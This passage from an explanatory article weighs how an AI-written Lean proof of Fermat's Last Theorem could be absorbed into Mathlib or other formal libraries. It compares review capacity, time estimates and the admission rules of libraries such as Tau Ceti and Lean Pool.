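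The Fermat code would overwhelm this system. At 250 lines each, the 10.5 million lines that aren't boilerplate would make 42,000 pull requests, which is 14 times the current backlog and 1,500 for each of the 28 maintainers.

AI reviewers could in principle clear much of this, but Mathlib does not currently accept AI reviews, according to Buzzard. Its contributors have discussed using AI for the more routine parts of reviewing. In *botbaki*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Kim Morrison (2026) quotes Joseph Myers asking why Mathlib shouldn't have detailed review instructions for AI, as people have written for the Linux kernel. Morrison answers that such a tool, botbaki, already exists. A tool like this can advise human reviewers while leaving the decision to merge to people.

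*MathlibPR* uses the history of real Mathlib pull requests to benchmark whether language models can judge if a change is ready to merge. Such a benchmark tests whether a model agrees with past reviewers, which matters more for merging than whether it can write a proof.

### How long Mathlib would need

Mathlib reached about 2.25 million lines in April 2026 after eight and a half years, an average of 265,000 a year. The version in *Lean Census*, from about half a year later, has 2.36 million. That suggests recent growth of roughly 200,000 lines a year, although the two counts may not use the same method. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) also describes Mathlib's growth as linear and attributes this to strict human review.

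At these rates, absorbing the Fermat proof would take:

| What Mathlib absorbs | Lines | Years at 265,000 a year | Years at 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code | 13 million | 49 | 65 |
| Without boilerplate | 10.5 million | 40 | 53 |
| Without boilerplate or verbatim copies | 8 to 9.5 million | 30 to 36 | 40 to 48 |
| A rewritten proof of human length (very rough) | 0.35 to 1.3 million | 1.3 to 5 | 1.8 to 6.5 |

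These estimates assume that Mathlib accepts nothing else in the meantime, that its reviewers work at the same pace, and that a line of this code takes as much effort as a line of any other. The last assumption is optimistic for the first three rows, because reviewers would reject most of the code as written. The annual totals for Mathlib's growth subtract deleted lines, so its reviewers handle more new lines than the totals show.

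The last row uses the earlier estimate of how long a human-written proof might be. That length is more realistic, but the row still assumes that all of Mathlib's growth would go to this material. If a tenth of the growth did, adding the rewritten proof would take 13 to 65 years. General versions of the theorems would add to the length, but Mathlib doesn't need everything in the proof. For example, a lemma that applies only to Frey curves has no obvious use in a general library.

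Even if Mathlib reviewed code ten times faster than it does now, it would still need about five years to review the proof as it stands, so the main decision is which pieces to rewrite. Faster review would help with those pieces.

### Rewriting selected pieces

Claude suggests that people develop the missing theory for Mathlib themselves and use the Fermat files "as a worked reference rather than a copy". The candidates for this work are the objects Mathlib lacked, such as Hecke algebras, Néron models and Tate curves.

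Merging the proof into Mathlib could involve replacing narrow statements with more general ones. For example, the agents' statement about Galois representations with matching traces covers only two dimensions and assumes that p is not 2. The general result behind it, the Brauer–Nesbitt theorem, compares all the coefficients of the characteristic polynomials, including the trace and determinant, and holds in any dimension and for every p.

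Somebody preparing this for Mathlib would therefore:

1. Look for an existing version in Mathlib and ask other contributors whether anyone is working on one.
2. State the general theorem about characteristic polynomials, using Mathlib's own definition of a representation.
3. Prove it in a series of small lemmas, each with a proper name.
4. Derive the two-dimensional statement about traces as a corollary.
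5. Submit the lemmas in small pull requests, disclosing any use of AI.

The Fermat code would help mostly with the fourth step. It shows exactly which special case a large proof needs and which hypotheses are enough for that case, and it gives the contributor a real application to test the new theorem on. It helps much less with the second step, where Mathlib's reviewers are strictest.

Deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching are a special case because the agents adapted part of that code from the Imperial project. People wrote the originals with Mathlib in mind, so upstreaming them makes more sense than cleaning up the agents' versions.

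The Imperial project already works this way with its own code. On the day of Anthropic's release, Buzzard wrote on Xena that his pull requests to Mathlib were continuing, and Mathlib's review system has a label for material from his project. That isn't evidence that he has used Anthropic's files. There seems to be no public example yet of a merged Mathlib contribution that reworks part of Anthropic's code. Three months is a short time for this, since a newcomer has to understand the code before joining the review queue.

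Funding might speed up merging. Anthropic offers grants for larger scientific projects and lists improving Lean or Mathlib as a possible use. A grant could pay a number theorist to spend a year turning the code on modular curves into Mathlib contributions. It would do less to shorten the review queue unless it also paid for reviewers.

### Other shared libraries

Mathlib is no longer the only option. Several libraries now accept AI-written mathematics, under very different rules:

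| Destination | What it admits | Who reviews | Who keeps it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau Ceti | AI-written code that follows a roadmap approved by people | AI, using rules written by people | AI agents, with hourly checks for a newer Mathlib |
| Lean Pool | Complete formalizations of known, named results | Automatic tests and AI, with human oversight | AI agents |
| AINTLIB | Number theory projects, including unfinished ones | AI | Claude agents, with daily Mathlib updates |
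| FormalFrontier | A collection of 44 AI-written libraries | – | – |
| Prove2Me | Any statement that compiles, and any proof that matches it | Lean, plus people for the main statements of public projects | Fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib |
| Standalone repository | Whatever its owner wants | Nobody, unless the owner arranges it | The owner |

A dash means that none of the sources named here describes the rule.

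### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is the most ambitious of these. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib's development, are incubating it. People write roadmaps of the theories to formalize, and AI agents write all the code. The library has 6.5 million lines according to *Lean Census*, nearly three times as many as Mathlib and half as many as the Fermat code.

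Tau Ceti's admission rules would keep out the Fermat code as it stands. Its README limits each pull request to 3,000 added lines and each new file to 1,250 lines, a stricter file limit than Mathlib's. The full 13 million lines would need more than 4,300 pull requests. The project also closes any pull request that depends on another one still waiting, so agents would have to get the bottom layer of the tree merged before submitting the next.

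AI reviewers also check each change for reuse, generality, naming and documentation, and look for statements that are true only because they apply to nothing. The theorems about Frey packages are statements of this kind, so a reviewer would have good reason to flag them.

The underlying theory fits Tau Ceti much better. Tau Ceti aims to cover foundational mathematics, roughly what a graduate student at a specialist conference would know, and leaves recent research to other projects. One of its existing roadmaps concerns Jacobians, which the Fermat agents also had to build. A number theorist could write a roadmap for modular curves or Néron models, and agents following it could use the Fermat code as a reference.

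Material that enters Tau Ceti won't automatically reach Mathlib. The project follows Mathlib's design decisions but has promised not to push code into Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may take what they like and rework it under the same open licence.

### Lean Pool and AINTLIB

Lean Pool is the most natural place for the whole proof because it archives independent projects and doesn't require them to share definitions. Ilin reports that it holds 211 projects with 3.2 million lines in total, and that 102 of the projects have AI-written proofs. One of the largest, on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, has 48,626 declarations, so neither size nor AI authorship is a barrier in principle.

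The Fermat proof meets Lean Pool's main conditions because it is complete, proves a famous theorem and uses only the three standard axioms. But Lean Pool forbids `set_option`, which many of the proof's 11,700 files presumably use to change their computing limits. It also limits the size of files and proofs and accepts only code under the Apache-2.0 or MIT licence.

Adding the proof would make Lean Pool five times as large. After one round of improvements, Lean Pool took about 27 minutes to build on a cloud machine, while the Fermat code takes nearly six hours on 96 cores. The machines differ, but the Fermat proof would clearly account for most of the archive's build time.

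Lean Pool has shown that agents can keep many unrelated projects up to date. When it moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of the 191 projects it then held failed to compile, and the archive built again after agents and follow-up work repaired them. Agents have also shortened the code, removing about 45,000 lines in one change and 55,000 in another. Removing just the Fermat code's copied lines would take dozens of changes that size.

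The evidence on AI review is weaker. Lean Pool's service has approved most submissions, but nobody has independently measured how often its verdicts were right. A review typically cost about $0.20 under the original system. The median rose to about $89 under a newer one, though that figure is based on only six reports. The project has since redesigned and paused the service. Ilin states that AI produced nearly all of the paper, except for one page, which is another reason to want outside checks.

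AINTLIB is closest to the Fermat code in subject and already includes flt-regular. Its agents clean up and generalize results after they are added, which is what the Fermat code most needs. According to its README, however, the source repository is private, and the README gives no procedure for outside submissions. Outsiders can read AINTLIB's explanatory web pages but can't import its code, so the library is of limited use to them. It also has only nine projects, and absorbing 13 million lines would change it completely.

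### FormalFrontier, Prove2Me and a separate repository

FormalFrontier's 44 libraries total 713,000 lines, so the Fermat code is 18 times as large as the entire collection. Many of the libraries depend on one another. *Lean Census* found that ten of them didn't build completely and that one used a different version of Mathlib from the rest, so the collection isn't yet maintained steadily enough for a proof this size.

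The Fermat theorems began on Prove2Me, which is still a good place to use them in further proofs. DAPLab lists 186 open projects, called missions, in areas including number theory and arithmetic geometry. But Prove2Me's cards can't be changed, so nobody can make an existing one more general, and each environment falls further behind Mathlib every month.

For now the code is in a standalone repository, which the Lean community recommends for projects that want to move quickly. This is the only option that requires no changes. It preserves the proof and lets anyone check it, but Anthropic, or someone willing to maintain a copy, would have to update the code as Lean changes.

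### Whether Mathlib should change

Critics of the present system argue that human review can't keep up. In eleven days, AI agents wrote several times as much code as Mathlib contains, and Mathlib still lacks definitions that much of research mathematics needs. Ilin calls Mathlib's linear growth concerning and hopes Lean Pool can publish formal proofs quickly and with little friction, as preprint servers do for papers. If formal mathematics has to wait for a few dozen volunteers to review it, people will build separate versions of the same theory.

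Some would relax the standards much further. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman welcomes a deliberately permissive proposal that promises little about quality or longevity. He or she argues for allowing `sorry` as well, because AI is good at finding proofs and could work on a library of known but unproved statements. Allowing `sorry` is sensible for a list of tasks but riskier for a library that other people build on, because they could do a great deal of work that relies on a false statement before anyone tries to prove it.

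Defenders of Mathlib's rules can argue that review keeps definitions consistent across the library and theorems general enough that later authors don't have to prove them again. The Fermat code, written without such review, repeats one lemma in more than 300 files. The library's maintainers may also spend years working around a bad definition that an agent can produce in minutes.

Tau Ceti's founders regard curating mathematics and making it clear as human work that belongs in Mathlib, and they want AI to supply correct, reusable material in bulk. They also argue that a definition earns trust as people prove more theorems with it and connect it to other theories. This is partly right, since a badly wrong definition usually causes problems eventually. But the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses the code's `IsModular`, and no known Lean proof shows that this agrees with the geometric definition,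 so heavy use within one project isn't enough to establish that a definition is right.

The division of labour also has drawbacks. When Mathlib adopts its own version of an object, Tau Ceti's agents have to switch to it and update everything they built on the old one. The AI also costs money, which could shut out mathematicians without funding, according to Tau Ceti's README. Finished AI versions may also discourage students from formalizing the same theory well, so the project has promised to delete material that gets in the way of a student's work.

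I find the case for separate libraries stronger than the case for lowering Mathlib's standards. Letting AI handle routine review comments would probably help human contributors immediately. But it would make little difference to the Fermat code, because a competent AI reviewer applying Mathlib's current rules would also reject its restricted theorems and duplicate definitions.
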